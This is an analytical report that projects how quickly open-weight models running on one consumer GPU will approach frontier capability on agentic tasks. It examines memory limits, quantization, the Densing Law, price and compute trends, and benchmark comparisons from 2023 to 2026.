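# Projecting the agentic capability of AI models that run on consumer GPUs

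## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is an AI system that reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The most capable models run in data centres, and people use them over the internet through the company that made them or a firm that hosts them. Anyone can download a smaller model, load it onto the graphics card of a gaming PC at home and use it without an internet connection.

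The home models are weaker than frontier models, which are the most capable models publicly available at a given date, whatever hardware they need. One measure of the gap is the lag, the time between a frontier model reaching some level of performance and a model on a single gaming card reaching the same level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated the lag at 6 to 12 months, using data that end in August 2025. It added that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

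Will the lag between frontier models and models that run on gaming cards shrink? In some published trend fits, a model's capability relative to its size doubles every few months. The memory on gaming cards, which limits how large a model they can hold, has grown slowly. If the first trend holds, the same card could run better and better models. But frontier models are improving too, and long tasks with many steps might require a minimum model size, however well the model is trained. The answer matters for AI safety because a capable model on a gaming card can run without any provider's knowledge or consent.

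### What a model is made of and where it has to fit

A parameter, or weight, is one of the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. Model names often include the parameter count. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released on December 4, 2026, has 35 billion (35B) parameters in its main network; the flagship of the same family, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). The smaller model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run them. Its licence also allows modification and commercial use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

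GPU memory (VRAM) is the fast memory on a graphics card. The card reads the model's weights from VRAM to generate each token, so a model that does not fit there runs slowly or not at all. Nvidia's RTX 3090, an older gaming card, has 24 GB, and the RTX 5090, the top card in the current range, has 32 GB.

Developers usually work with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, 35 billion parameters take 70 GB, more than twice what the largest gaming card holds. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models locally, lists the sizes for the new Qwen model: 40.5 GB at 8 bits, 20.5 to 24.7 GB at 4 bits, and about 10 GB at the lowest precision. A 32 GB card can hold the 4-bit versions but not the 8-bit one.

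The "A3B" in Qwen4-35B-A3B means that the model has about 3 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which has many alternative blocks of parameters and passes each token through only a few of them. This makes the model faster but not smaller, because the next token may need different blocks and so all of them must stay in storage. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the active part would fit on a gaming card, but the whole model would take about 276 GB. A dense model, such as Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.8-27B, uses all its parameters for every token.

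Even the parameter count has become somewhat ambiguous. The page that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, keeps for the new model on the file-sharing site Hugging Face lists 57 billion parameters, not 35 billion. The other 22 billion are in a lookup table of text patterns, which software can leave on an ordinary solid-state disk and read a few rows at a time. Unsloth's file sizes are consistent with this. The full 8-bit download is 62.3 GB, about 22 GB more than the part that needs fast memory, and 22 billion parameters take up 22 GB at one byte each. So a developer can now add parameters, at least of this kind, without increasing the GPU memory a model needs.

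Besides the weights, memory must also hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text a model has already read so that it need not compute them again. The cache usually grows with the length of the text. A model that opens twenty source files in search of a bug has all twenty in its cache. The smallest 4-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B leaves only a few gigabytes for the cache on a 24 GB card, and Unsloth warns users to allow for it separately. The model accepts more than a million tokens, and TechNode reports that Alibaba combined two techniques to reduce the memory long texts require.

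An agentic task is one that a model completes through many steps with tools, such as fixing a bug. The model reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. The final state of the code determines whether it succeeded. Models write a great deal along the way. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 110,000 tokens per task across a mixed set of nine evaluations, and Nanbeige4.3-33B, a model of similar size, averaged 158,000.

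Agentic work also exposes failures that other tests miss. Inkling 2 Mini, a 26B model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. But Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that the first independent test of real coding work ranked Inkling lower because the model read the code and never edited a file.

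### What counts as consumer hardware

Consumer hardware here means one gaming card, which in December 2026 has at most 32 GB of GPU memory. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) judged that 24 GB is enough to run Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, that 32 GB is comfortable, and that 48 GB removes most of the compromises. The definition excludes Nvidia's 48 GB and 72 GB cards, which are sold for workstations. It also excludes machines with two gaming cards, though many enthusiasts own them.

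A laptop with 128 GB of unified memory, which the processor and graphics chip share, is the case most likely to cause confusion. It can hold four times as much as the largest gaming card, enough for a model with well over 100 billion parameters at 4 bits. The usable amount is somewhat less because the operating system and open programs share the same memory. This memory is generally slower than a gaming card's, so a large dense model generates text slowly on the laptop. A mixture-of-experts model suits it much better because the laptop has to read only a few billion parameters per token. Reports that near-frontier models "run at home" can refer to either kind of machine, and a result on the laptop is weak evidence of what the card can do.

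Software can also let a computer run a model too large for its graphics card by keeping part of the model in ordinary memory, though the model then runs more slowly. The projections cover only models that fit on the card.

### What a projection depends on

The capability of the best model one card can run depends on how many parameters fit on the card and how much capability each parameter provides. How far that model lags behind the frontier also depends on how fast the frontier advances.

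Researchers usually measure capability per parameter by comparing a model with a fixed family of reference models in several sizes. The model's effective parameter size is the number of parameters a model in that family would need to match its score. Dividing this by the actual parameter count gives the capability density. If the reference family would need 70 billion parameters to match a 35-billion-parameter model, that model has a density of 2.

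At 4 bits per parameter, 32 GB of memory holds at most 64 billion parameters, with no room left for the KV cache. Card makers can raise that limit by adding memory, and developers can raise it by storing parameters in fewer bits. Card makers have added memory slowly, and a shortage of memory chips now makes it harder. Developers have already made much of the possible gain from using fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 made models four times smaller, and going from 4 bits to 1 could shrink them by only another factor of four.

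The frontier can move a long way in a few weeks. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, launched the current version of its Intelligence Index on October 27, the top score was 58. By the end of November it was 65. The best score for a model that fits on one card also rose, from 20 in early November to 25 on December 4. These four scores don't show whether the gap is closing or widening, because points on such an index are not equal steps in difficulty.

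Even if capability per parameter doubles every few months, small models won't necessarily catch up with frontier models soon, because frontier models gain from the same improvements. Qwen4-Max, for example, has roughly 70 times as many parameters as Qwen4-35B-A3B. If a better training method doubles the effective size of both, the small model becomes much better, but the large one still has roughly 70 times its effective size.

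Frontier models seem to be getting more efficient. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matches the score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. This evidence is indirect, because cost per task depends on prices and the number of tokens as well as model size. Still, the laboratories with the most researchers are probably getting more capability out of each parameter.

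A short doubling time is a good reason to expect next year's model that fits on a consumer GPU to beat this year's. Shrinking the lag behind frontier models would also require some other change, such as improvements that help small models more than large ones, GPU memory that grows faster than frontier models do, or a slowdown at the frontier. The lag could also grow if laboratories use each efficiency gain to build even larger models.

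### The position in December 2026

The Intelligence Index is a convenient common scale because it covers both kinds of model, and a good part of it is agentic. Coding and scientific work in a terminal (a window in which the user types commands) account for 40 percent of the score. One component, FrontierCode 2.0, grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Another consists of 70 scientific research tasks. The rest of the index includes office work, physics problems, exam questions and factual recall. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 on the current version, version 5, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reported a score of 52 on an earlier version.

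Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Intelligence Index score, 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The new Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25, the highest of any model that fits on one card. 智东西 reports that this is also the highest score of any model under 150 billion parameters, two points above the 124B Ling-3.2-air. Three models tie for second among those that fit on one card, at 20: Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B, the last from the research team of a Chinese recruitment platform. The table also includes three weaker models for comparison, with scores from Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under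 4B active parameters* (2026).

| Open-weight model | Parameters | Active per token | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35B, plus lookup table | 3B | 25 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33B | 33B | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 27B | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26B | 3B | 20 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36B | 4B | 14 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15B | 2.8B | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30B | 30B | 6 |

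Models of nearly the same size score from 6 to 25, so parameter count alone predicts very little at this scale. MiniCPM5 has half the parameters of Meta's Muse Glimmer but scores almost twice as high.

Which model is at the frontier also depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on GDPx, a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design and finance, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. A frontier score does not mean that a model can do a job unsupervised. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

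A model's overall score can be a poor guide to how well it does a particular kind of agentic work. Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8-27B both have an overall score of 20, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a terminal, Nanbeige completes 30 percent of the tasks and Qwen 6 percent. On FrontierCode, Qwen leads by 15 percent to 11 percent. Qwen4-35B-A3B also looks much stronger on one agentic benchmark than on another, with 61.8 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and 21.2 on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.1. The lag for agentic work may therefore differ for each kind of task.

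## Trend fits: how fast capability per parameter has grown

The best-known estimate of growth in capability per parameter is a trend line called the Densing Law. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai et al., 2024) compared 29 open-weight models and found that the highest capability density on record doubled about every 3.3 months. The researchers came from Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a Chinese developer of small models. A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

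At 3.5 months per doubling, density grows almost 11-fold in a year. If that rate held for agentic work, a gaming card that holds a 35B model today could in a year hold one as capable as today's 375B models.

### How the researchers measured density

The hard part of measuring density is finding a model's effective parameter size. Xiao and colleagues modelled how size affects loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and how loss affects benchmark scores. They then worked backwards from a model's score to its effective size.

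They began by training reference models in six sizes, from 0.005B to 0.8B parameters, on the text that ModelBest had used for its own MiniCPM-3-4B. Each size read several different amounts of text, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. The researchers then measured how improbable each reference model found the correct answers to benchmark questions. For this purpose an answer included the reasoning that leads to it, which they had GPT-4o write out. To the results they fitted the curve

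L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. The first term shrinks as the model gets larger and the second as it reads more text.

Models this small mostly guess at random on the benchmarks, so they can't show how a lower loss turns into a higher score. For that step, the researchers used better-trained MiniCPM-3 models with 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, including snapshots from partway through training. They fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid:

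S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

S is the score, and c, γ, l and d are again constants. The curve is flat at both ends because models with very high loss can only guess, and models with very low loss are already close to the maximum score.

To rate some other model, the researchers start from its score and use the sigmoid in reverse to find L̂, the loss that goes with that score. They then ask how many parameters a reference model would need to reach that loss after reading a fixed one trillion tokens (D₀):

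N̂ = ((L̂ − bD₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

N̂ is the effective parameter size. MiniCPM-3-4B and Google's Gemma-2-9B both had densities of about 3, so the 4B model performs about as well as a 12B reference model. Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1.

Finally, the researchers plotted density against release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the record values:

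ln(ρ_max) = At + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density so far and t is the number of days since Llama-1. The fitted slope A is 0.0073, which means the highest density doubles every 95 days. Rounding A to 0.007 gives the headline figure of 3.3 months. The fit is close, with an R² of about 0.91.

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth to more and better training text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. The formula's reference models are all trained on one trillion tokens, so training a model on more than that raises its density. Owners of gaming cards benefit because the model gets better without getting bigger. But developers need more compute to train on more text, and the supply of good text is limited.

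### Weak points in the method

The reference curve extends far beyond the models used to fit it. The largest reference model had 0.83 billion parameters and read at most 50 billion tokens. A density of 3 gives Gemma-2-9B an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the largest reference model, and the formula assumes 20 times as much text. The researchers tested their predictions on two larger models that they had kept out of the fit, but this checked the step from loss to score, not the step from size to loss, where the long extrapolation occurs.

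The last formula also magnifies errors. If α is 0.3, a plausible value for language models, a 10 percent error in the term in brackets changes the effective size by more than a third. The formula breaks down for very good models, because a reference model trained on only a trillion tokens still has some loss, bD₀^(−β), however many parameters it has. As a model's implied loss approaches that floor, its effective size goes to infinity, and a tiny gain in score looks like a huge gain in density. This may not have mattered much in 2024, but it matters more for small models trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

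Fitting the line to record-setters makes sense for some purposes, because someone with a gaming card can pick the best model available. But density estimates are noisy, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. This bias increases as developers release more models each year, so it can add to the apparent growth.

MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the densest models, comes from the group that created the density measure. It was trained on the same text as the reference models, yet it scores as well as a reference model three times its size. Better text can't explain this difference, but MiniCPM-3-4B may have trained for longer, or the extrapolated curve may be inaccurate.

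Leaked test questions are another source of error. Developers often mix question-and-answer material into a model's basic training, and some of it resembles the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their density estimates inaccurate and leave the problem to future work. They tried to limit it by testing only base models, which have not yet been separately trained to follow instructions.

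The Densing Law measures base models, which makes its result less useful for predicting agentic capability, because developers mostly teach a model to call tools and recover from errors after the base model is finished. Its five benchmarks don't test agentic skills either. MMLU consists of exam questions, BBH of logic problems and MATH of math problems, while HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs. The model answers each question once, without tools.

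The researchers acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, and that some developers over-optimise for popular tests. They also note that parameter count is a poor basis for comparing models that reason at length, and suggest measuring the computation used to reach an answer instead. This problem has become more serious. When Artificial Analysis tested the Qwen3.5 family in March 2026, the 2B model used nearly twice the 202 million tokens that GPT-5.2 Codex had used. Some of the apparent growth in capability per parameter therefore comes from small models generating much more text.

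Using MMLU alone, Xiao and colleagues found that density doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT's release and every 95 days after it. They credit the faster growth to more investment and to the arrival of good small open-weight models that other groups could build on. Their forecast that the trend will last for a considerable time assumes that investment will continue.

Few outside researchers have assessed the Densing Law. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no growth in factual recall per parameter. Benjamin and Lawrence reproduced Li's work and confirmed that result, but they don't think it refutes the law in general, because the law wasn't meant to cover recall of rare facts. They also call the Densing Law paper "very suspect", but don't give their reasons.

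### A backtest on newer models

The journal version's data end in April 2025, so later models can test the trend. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, in September 2024. November 2026 is 26 months later, enough time for the required parameter count to halve 7.4 times at 3.5 months per halving. Under the law, a model with about 0.4 billion parameters should match Qwen2.5-72B by then.

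Published scores make this look very unlikely. Qwen3.5-0.8B has twice that many parameters, yet Qwen reports that, with reasoning turned on, it scores 11.9 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Guessing would give 25 percent, because each question has four options. A score that far below chance probably means that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

But Qwen3.5-0.8B dates from about March 2026, when, according to the law, matching Qwen2.5-72B still required 2 billion parameters. It is fairer to compare the Qwen3.5 models with smaller and more recent predecessors. The table compares them with four such models, using Qwen's published scores for its smallest models and for the 4B and 9B versions.

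| Older model | Months until Qwen3.5 | Size the law implies for its equal | Qwen3.5 model compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 0.23B | 0.8B | Lower in all 13 comparisons |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 7 | 1B | 2B | Lower in all 13 comparisons |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 7 | 7.5B | 9B | Higher on 3 of 4 tests |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7 | 30B | 9B | Higher on 4 of 4 tests |

The small models fall well short of the law's prediction. Qwen3.5-0.8B is more than three times the size the law implies, but it scores 42.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 56.5 for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3.5-2B is twice the implied size and scores 66.5 against 74.0 for Qwen3-4B-2507. So for small models, ten months was not enough to halve the size needed for a given score.

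The law fits well at 9B. Qwen3.5-9B roughly matches a model more than three times its size from seven months earlier, which means the number of parameters needed for the same performance halved about every four months. Compared with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, progress looks even faster than the law implies. Some of this apparent progress comes from a difference in design, since both larger models are mixtures of experts, which generally perform worse per stored parameter than dense models like Qwen3.5-9B. The four tests also consist of exam questions, on which developers have had years to improve.

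The law concerns the best models of each size, and Qwen's smallest models aren't among them. Artificial Analysis reported in May 2026 that MiniCPM5-1B scored 17.9 on the version of its Intelligence Index then in use, ahead of Qwen3.5-2B at 16.3 and Qwen3.5-0.8B at 10.5. That halves the parameters needed to match Qwen3.5-2B in two or three months, which is in line with the law. MiniCPM5-1B's developer, OpenBMB, was founded by ModelBest and Tsinghua's language-processing group, so the law's best recent support at this size comes from a lab with ties to the researchers who proposed it. Even so, MiniCPM5-1B has more than twice the 0.4 billion parameters that the law allows for November.

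Estimates of how fast agentic capability per parameter has grown depend on the benchmark. MiniCPM5-2B, which OpenBMB released around September 2026, beats Qwen3.5-4B by 46.4 to 33.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in code. It loses by 14.4 to 28.2 on the harder SWE-bench Pro and by 8.6 to 25.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, as eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* reports. The first result alone would suggest that agentic capability per parameter more than doubled in six months, but the other two suggest that it didn't double. OpenBMB ran or reproduced most of these tests itself. SWE-bench Verified is also the oldest and best known of the three, so its scores are the most likely to reflect tuning for the test.

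### Price and training compute

Other researchers measure how quickly the cost of a given level of performance falls. A model can become much cheaper to run or train without needing less memory, so these figures are not interchangeable with density, although people often quote them as if they were.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, and looked at models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science questions and competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is similar but much less certain, because it is based on only 19 models.

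Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their margins as competition increases, rather than from better models. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues took the trend for open-weight models, which nobody can mark up by much because any firm can host them, and divided out the improvement in hardware. The remaining fall was a factor of about 3 a year.

Even this figure doesn't measure capability per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model costs less to run than a dense model of the same size but needs just as much memory. A model that reaches the same answer in half as many tokens costs half as much to run, but its weights take up the same memory. Quantization does save memory, but it removes no parameters, so the saving doesn't show up in density.

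Estimates of price trends also depend on the regression method. The LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every …* fitted the same data from a coding benchmark, Aider Polyglot, with three standard methods and found halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months. The slowest rate implies that prices fall 31-fold in a year, and the fastest 3,200-fold. The post also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

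The main recent estimate for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind. They combined scores from about 40 benchmarks to place about 200 models on a single capability scale. They assumed that each model has one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number, much as chess ratings can describe both players and puzzles. They then separated frontier models' progress into a part due to more compute and a part due to better methods, and concluded that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

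The table puts the main estimates side by side.

| What falls at equal performance | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (Densing Law, journal version) | 11 | 3.5 months |
| Price, most cost-effective models (*The Price of Progress*) | 5 to 10 | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Price, open-weight models, hardware gains removed (*The Price of Progress*) | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Training compute (Ho and colleagues) | 6 | 4.6 months |

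The rates differ more than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's parameter count is proportional to the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a sixfold yearly saving in training compute would shrink a model by a factor of only about 2.4 a year, or by half every nine months. The factor of 3 a year for adjusted prices would mean a halving every seven or eight months, if the cost of running a model were proportional to its size. Both conversions are rough. Developers can depart from the square-root rule by training a small model on far more text than would be efficient, which uses extra compute to save memory. This is probably one reason the Densing Law's rate is so much faster.

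Researchers also disagree about which models to measure. Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much better methods help at the frontier, rather than to measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up progress can be faster because later developers know that the goal is achievable and can use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's output. In an appendix to their paper, they estimated catch-up progress directly from the least compute that had sufficed for each level of capability at each date. The estimates ranged from a 2-fold to a 400-fold fall per year, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered the method quite unreliable and kept it out of the main results.

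Direct estimates of catch-up may run too high. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than necessary, the next one will look like a breakthrough. Newer models are also more likely to be tuned for the benchmarks, and many reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use. On the other hand, it makes little sense to exclude distilled models when estimating how soon a capability will spread, because developers will keep using strong models to train weaker ones.

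Catch-up is the more relevant of the two for estimating the lag between frontier models and models that run on a gaming card. But the range for training compute is wide and uncertain, and we can infer little about model size from it because developers may use the saved compute to train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell. They attribute the rising cost to larger models and longer reasoning.

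### Whether small models gain less

The Densing Law assumes that progress is equally fast at every model size. According to Tsinghua University, the underlying hypothesis is that models of different sizes should all have the same density if developers make them by the same process and train them fully. If this is wrong, there is no single doubling time for capability per parameter, and a rate measured on 9B models can't be used to predict what 1B models will do.

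The backtest suggests that the law is wrong below about 2B parameters. Price data show a similar pattern across levels of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA's hardest subset fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. When a level of performance has only recently been reached, the models that reach it may be much larger than necessary, which leaves plenty of room to shrink them, but much of that room is gone once small models can reach it too. The law may therefore be roughly right about the first few halvings in model size after a frontier model appears and increasingly wrong about later ones. That would explain how a 9B model could catch up with much larger ones in seven months while progress from 72B to 0.4B seems to have stalled.

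The best direct evidence on the effect of model size comes from KINA, a knowledge benchmark. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that a dense Qwen3 model with ten times as many parameters scores about 7.6 points higher, and that this difference nearly doubles to 14.8 points in the next generation, Qwen3.5. The paper cautions that differences in later training could account for some of the increase. The advantage of size also seems to shrink among the largest models. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B but scores only four points higher. A knowledge test probably favours large models more than a coding test would.

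Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B, one of the best open-weight models of 2024, had a lower density than much smaller models. They think nobody could afford to train such a large model to its full potential. If so, small models gained on large ones in those years partly because the large ones were undertrained, and this advantage will disappear as developers get better at training large models. The researchers also looked at five models made by cutting down or distilling a larger one. The four with 4 billion parameters or fewer were each less dense than the model they came from, while the fifth, Gemma-2-9B, was denser. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the four smaller models needed more training.

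*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an influential earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023, addressed the broader question of whether better methods help more when a developer has more compute. It examined whether new methods had changed how steeply performance improves with scale, found the effect negligible, and left it out of its main model. That model implied a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency over the period for small and large training runs alike.

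In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in small-scale experiments and could not. They took a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed its modern improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. With the switch to the transformer itself included, the combined gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixtures of experts still left the total below 100-fold.

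To find the missing gains, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, in a range of sizes. The transformer's lead grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the two curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gave a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text added another factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale brought the total to 3,360. The switch to transformers and the better rule, whose benefits both grow with scale, made up 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

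These extrapolations go far beyond the experiments, in which the largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters. The study also covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out training in long reasoning and tool use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large scale as conclusively shown, which is more than experiments of this size can support. The experiments do give good reason to doubt that there is a single rate of progress for everyone.

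In this study, "small" means trained with little compute. A model with few parameters can still have a very large training budget, so the results don't show that models for gaming cards gain little. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is more than 50 times the 2023 budget for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their largest gains. A method that helps only with a lot of training compute can therefore still benefit a model that fits on one card, unless it also needs a lot of parameters. The evidence that progress favors models with more parameters comes from Qwen3.5 and KINA and is more limited.

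The experiments also raise a problem for any measure that compares models with a fixed reference, as density does. Suppose a developer trains transformers with more compute each year but never changes the method. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, only because the transformer's lead widens with scale, and doesn't grow at all when measured against other transformers. The Densing Law compares every model with the extrapolated curve of one family from 2024. If newer methods make performance rise more steeply with size or training than it did in that family, density will go up even when small models get no closer to the large models of their time.

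Any bias toward large scale may partly reflect what developers have chosen to work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that under a long-term limit on compute, researchers might find ways to make ever better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Memory similarly limits anyone developing a model for a gaming card. OpenBMB chooses to work within that limit, and its 1B model overtook a 2B model within three months.

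## Observation on fixed hardware: what one card or one laptop could run, year by year

A more direct way to track small models is to keep the hardware fixed and record the score of the best model it could run at each date. This requires no reference curve. It can't separate the effect of better training from that of fitting more parameters into each gigabyte, but the owner of a card benefits from both.

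### One gaming card, 2023 to 2025

The estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag comes from an August 2025 study by Epoch AI. Epoch first estimated the largest model that each generation's top gaming card could hold. It set aside about 7 GB for the KV cache and 2 GB for software overhead, and assumed that 4-bit weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter on average. That leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on the 32 GB RTX 5090.

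Epoch then fitted two trend lines for each of four measures, one to the record scores of frontier models and one to the record scores of models under the size limit. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines. It was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro and 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was 12.4 months on LMArena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

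The study is good evidence about answering questions but weak evidence about agentic work, because none of its four measures is chiefly agentic. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro consist of exam questions, and LMArena votes are mostly about chat replies. The Intelligence Index of the time included both exams, so it isn't an independent check on them. A model could do well on all four measures without being able to fix a bug in a repository, and the developers of small models are more likely to tune for such tests.

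The memory calculation also suits short conversations better than agentic work, because the 7 GB cache holds only about 8,000 tokens. Epoch notes that reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens of output, which would need a cache of about 16 GB. By the same formula, the largest model that fits would then have about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 11 billion on the RTX 4090. Developers have since found ways to shrink the cache.

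Epoch's data also show how the gap changed over time. The table compares the best model within the card's limit with the best frontier model in the data, using scores from the version of the Intelligence Index then in use.

| Date | Best model for one card | Score | Frontier model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 20 | GPT-4o | 30 | 10 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 (14B) | 28 | o1 | 52 | 24 |
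| Early March 2025 | QwQ-32B | 48 | o3-mini | 55 | 7 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 53 | Grok 4 | 68 | 15 |

The gap between frontier models and those that run on consumer GPUs more than doubled when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Three months later, Alibaba had a 32B reasoning model that closed most of the gap. By July, the gap had widened again. An average lag doesn't show these changes, and a trend based on any two of these dates could show the gap growing or shrinking, depending on the dates chosen.

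On LMArena, Epoch found that models that fit on one card were improving faster than frontier models, by 125 rating points a year against 80. In August 2025 the best small model in its data was 79 points behind GPT-5. Small models are unlikely to close that gap in about 21 months, by the spring of 2027, as those rates would imply, because frontier developers can apply the same methods to much larger models. The faster improvement probably came from the spread of reasoning, or from voters finding it harder to tell good answers apart.

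Sources disagree about which model is the best that a consumer card can run. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Artificial Analysis called OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent model that a consumer GPU could run. In Epoch's data, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 scored four points higher on the index. The Qwen model has about 31 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b about 22 billion, so the answer may depend on how much memory the card has.

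### One laptop, 2024 to 2026

The top MacBook Pro had 128 GB of unified memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, picked the best open-weight model that this laptop could run at five or more tokens per second on each of five dates. On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, the models' scores were 10 for May 2024, 16 for October 2024, 14 for March 2025, 33 for October 2025 and 47 for May 2026.

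The dip to 14 in March 2025 is a mistake, because Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 16, was still available. The true figure was probably well above 16, because QwQ-32B came out that month. In Epoch's data, which use an older version of the index, QwQ-32B scored 48 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 26.

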